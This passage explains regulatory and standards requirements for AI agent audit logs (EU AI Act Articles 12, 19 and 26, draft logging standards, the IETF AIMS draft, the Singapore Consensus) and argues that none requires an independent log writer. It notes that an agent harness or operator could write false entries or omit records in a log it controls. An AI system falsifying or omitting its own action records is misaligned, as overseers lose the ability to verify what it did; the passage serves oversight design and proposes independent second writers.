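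Replacing a field with its fingerprint doesn't always hide the field's value. There are only a million possible amounts from £0.01 to £10,000, so someone with the fingerprint of a payment amount could hash each one until they found a match. Adding a long random number to the amount before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator reveals that number only to the auditor.

If a company arranges for its model provider to delete prompts immediately, it gets better privacy but can no longer rely on the provider for an outside copy of them.

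### What the rules say about who writes the log

Laws and standards that deal with logs of this kind include the EU's AI Act, two draft standards on AI logging, a draft on agent identity called AIMS, and the Singapore Consensus.

| Rule | What it asks for | Does it say who must write the log? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems that can log events automatically | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Keeping the logs for at least six months | No, only who must keep it |
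| prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Unclear, as both were still drafts in September 2026 |
| AIMS | Tamper-evident audit records | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Logs that let others reconstruct and verify an agent's actions | It says who builds and configures the logging, but does not require an independent writer |

**The AI Act.** These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, under which an AI component can count as high-risk. An agent that pays paper suppliers probably falls under neither.

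The European Commission's *Article 12* sets the basic requirement that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. A log that the harness writes about itself would apparently qualify, though one that somebody fills in by hand would not.

The rest of the article covers the log's purpose and contents. Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), a copy of the official text, lists the purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. According to the copy of Article 12(3) published by DATUREX (2024), their logs must include:

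- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list doesn't specify which component or organisation must write the entries.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to keep logs for at least six months "to the extent such logs are under their control" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Neither article forbids an outside log, but a company can most easily alter the logs it controls.

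The July 2026 amendment delayed Articles 12, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. The European Union gave delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the main reason.

The rules cover a high-risk system that was on the market before their start date for that system only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Agents change often, so many may lose this exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change. The European Commission can also limit Articles 12 and 19 for some Annex I products where other EU product law gives equivalent protection. Its planned guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26 could still address who should write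 the log.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging. If the EU formally recognises it as a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. Any rule it sets on who writes the log could therefore matter more in practice than the lack of one in Article 12. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists its status in late September 2026 as "Under Approval". ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on the same subject, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August. *Auditable Claims* was written without access to either text, so it leaves open whether they specify who writes the log.

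Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues proposed in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that existing login and permission standards be applied to agents instead of inventing new ones. An IETF working group has since taken up the work as AIMS. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, section 11 of the September 2026 draft states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement applies to software that implements the draft and is not a legal duty.

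A harness could apparently meet the requirement by adding a hash chain to its own log, but that would not stop it from writing false entries. AIMS does better on approvals because a separate authorisation server grants permissions, and a click in the agent's own chat window is not enough by itself. *Auditable Claims* proposes closing the gap for actions through guidance that each operator name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely reconcile the two logs.

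Another draft on the IETF's website, an individual proposal on evidence of what agents have done, points out that operators can change the logs they control and proposes evidence records that an independent party holds. It also requires omissions to be detectable, which independent custody alone won't achieve if the custodian stores only what the operator sends.

**The Singapore Consensus** (Bengio et al.) is voluntary guidance from researchers, companies and governments. It divides the work of logging between developers and deployers, and asks whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents to keep the agents' logs coherent. All of these parties may have something to hide if a run goes badly.

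Bengio and colleagues are stricter about stopping an agent than about logging it. Their examples of good practice include stop mechanisms that are "architecturally independent of agent control". Their examples for logs include tamper-evidence, detailed capture of tool calls and real-time access, but not independence from the agent or the operator.

A buyer can ask for more than these rules require. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests three questions for a vendor: who writes each record, which record the agent does not write, and whether the buyer's auditor can obtain that record. Before the paper-buying company hires a vendor to run its payment agent, it could write the answers into the contract and name an outsider to hold the checkpoints.
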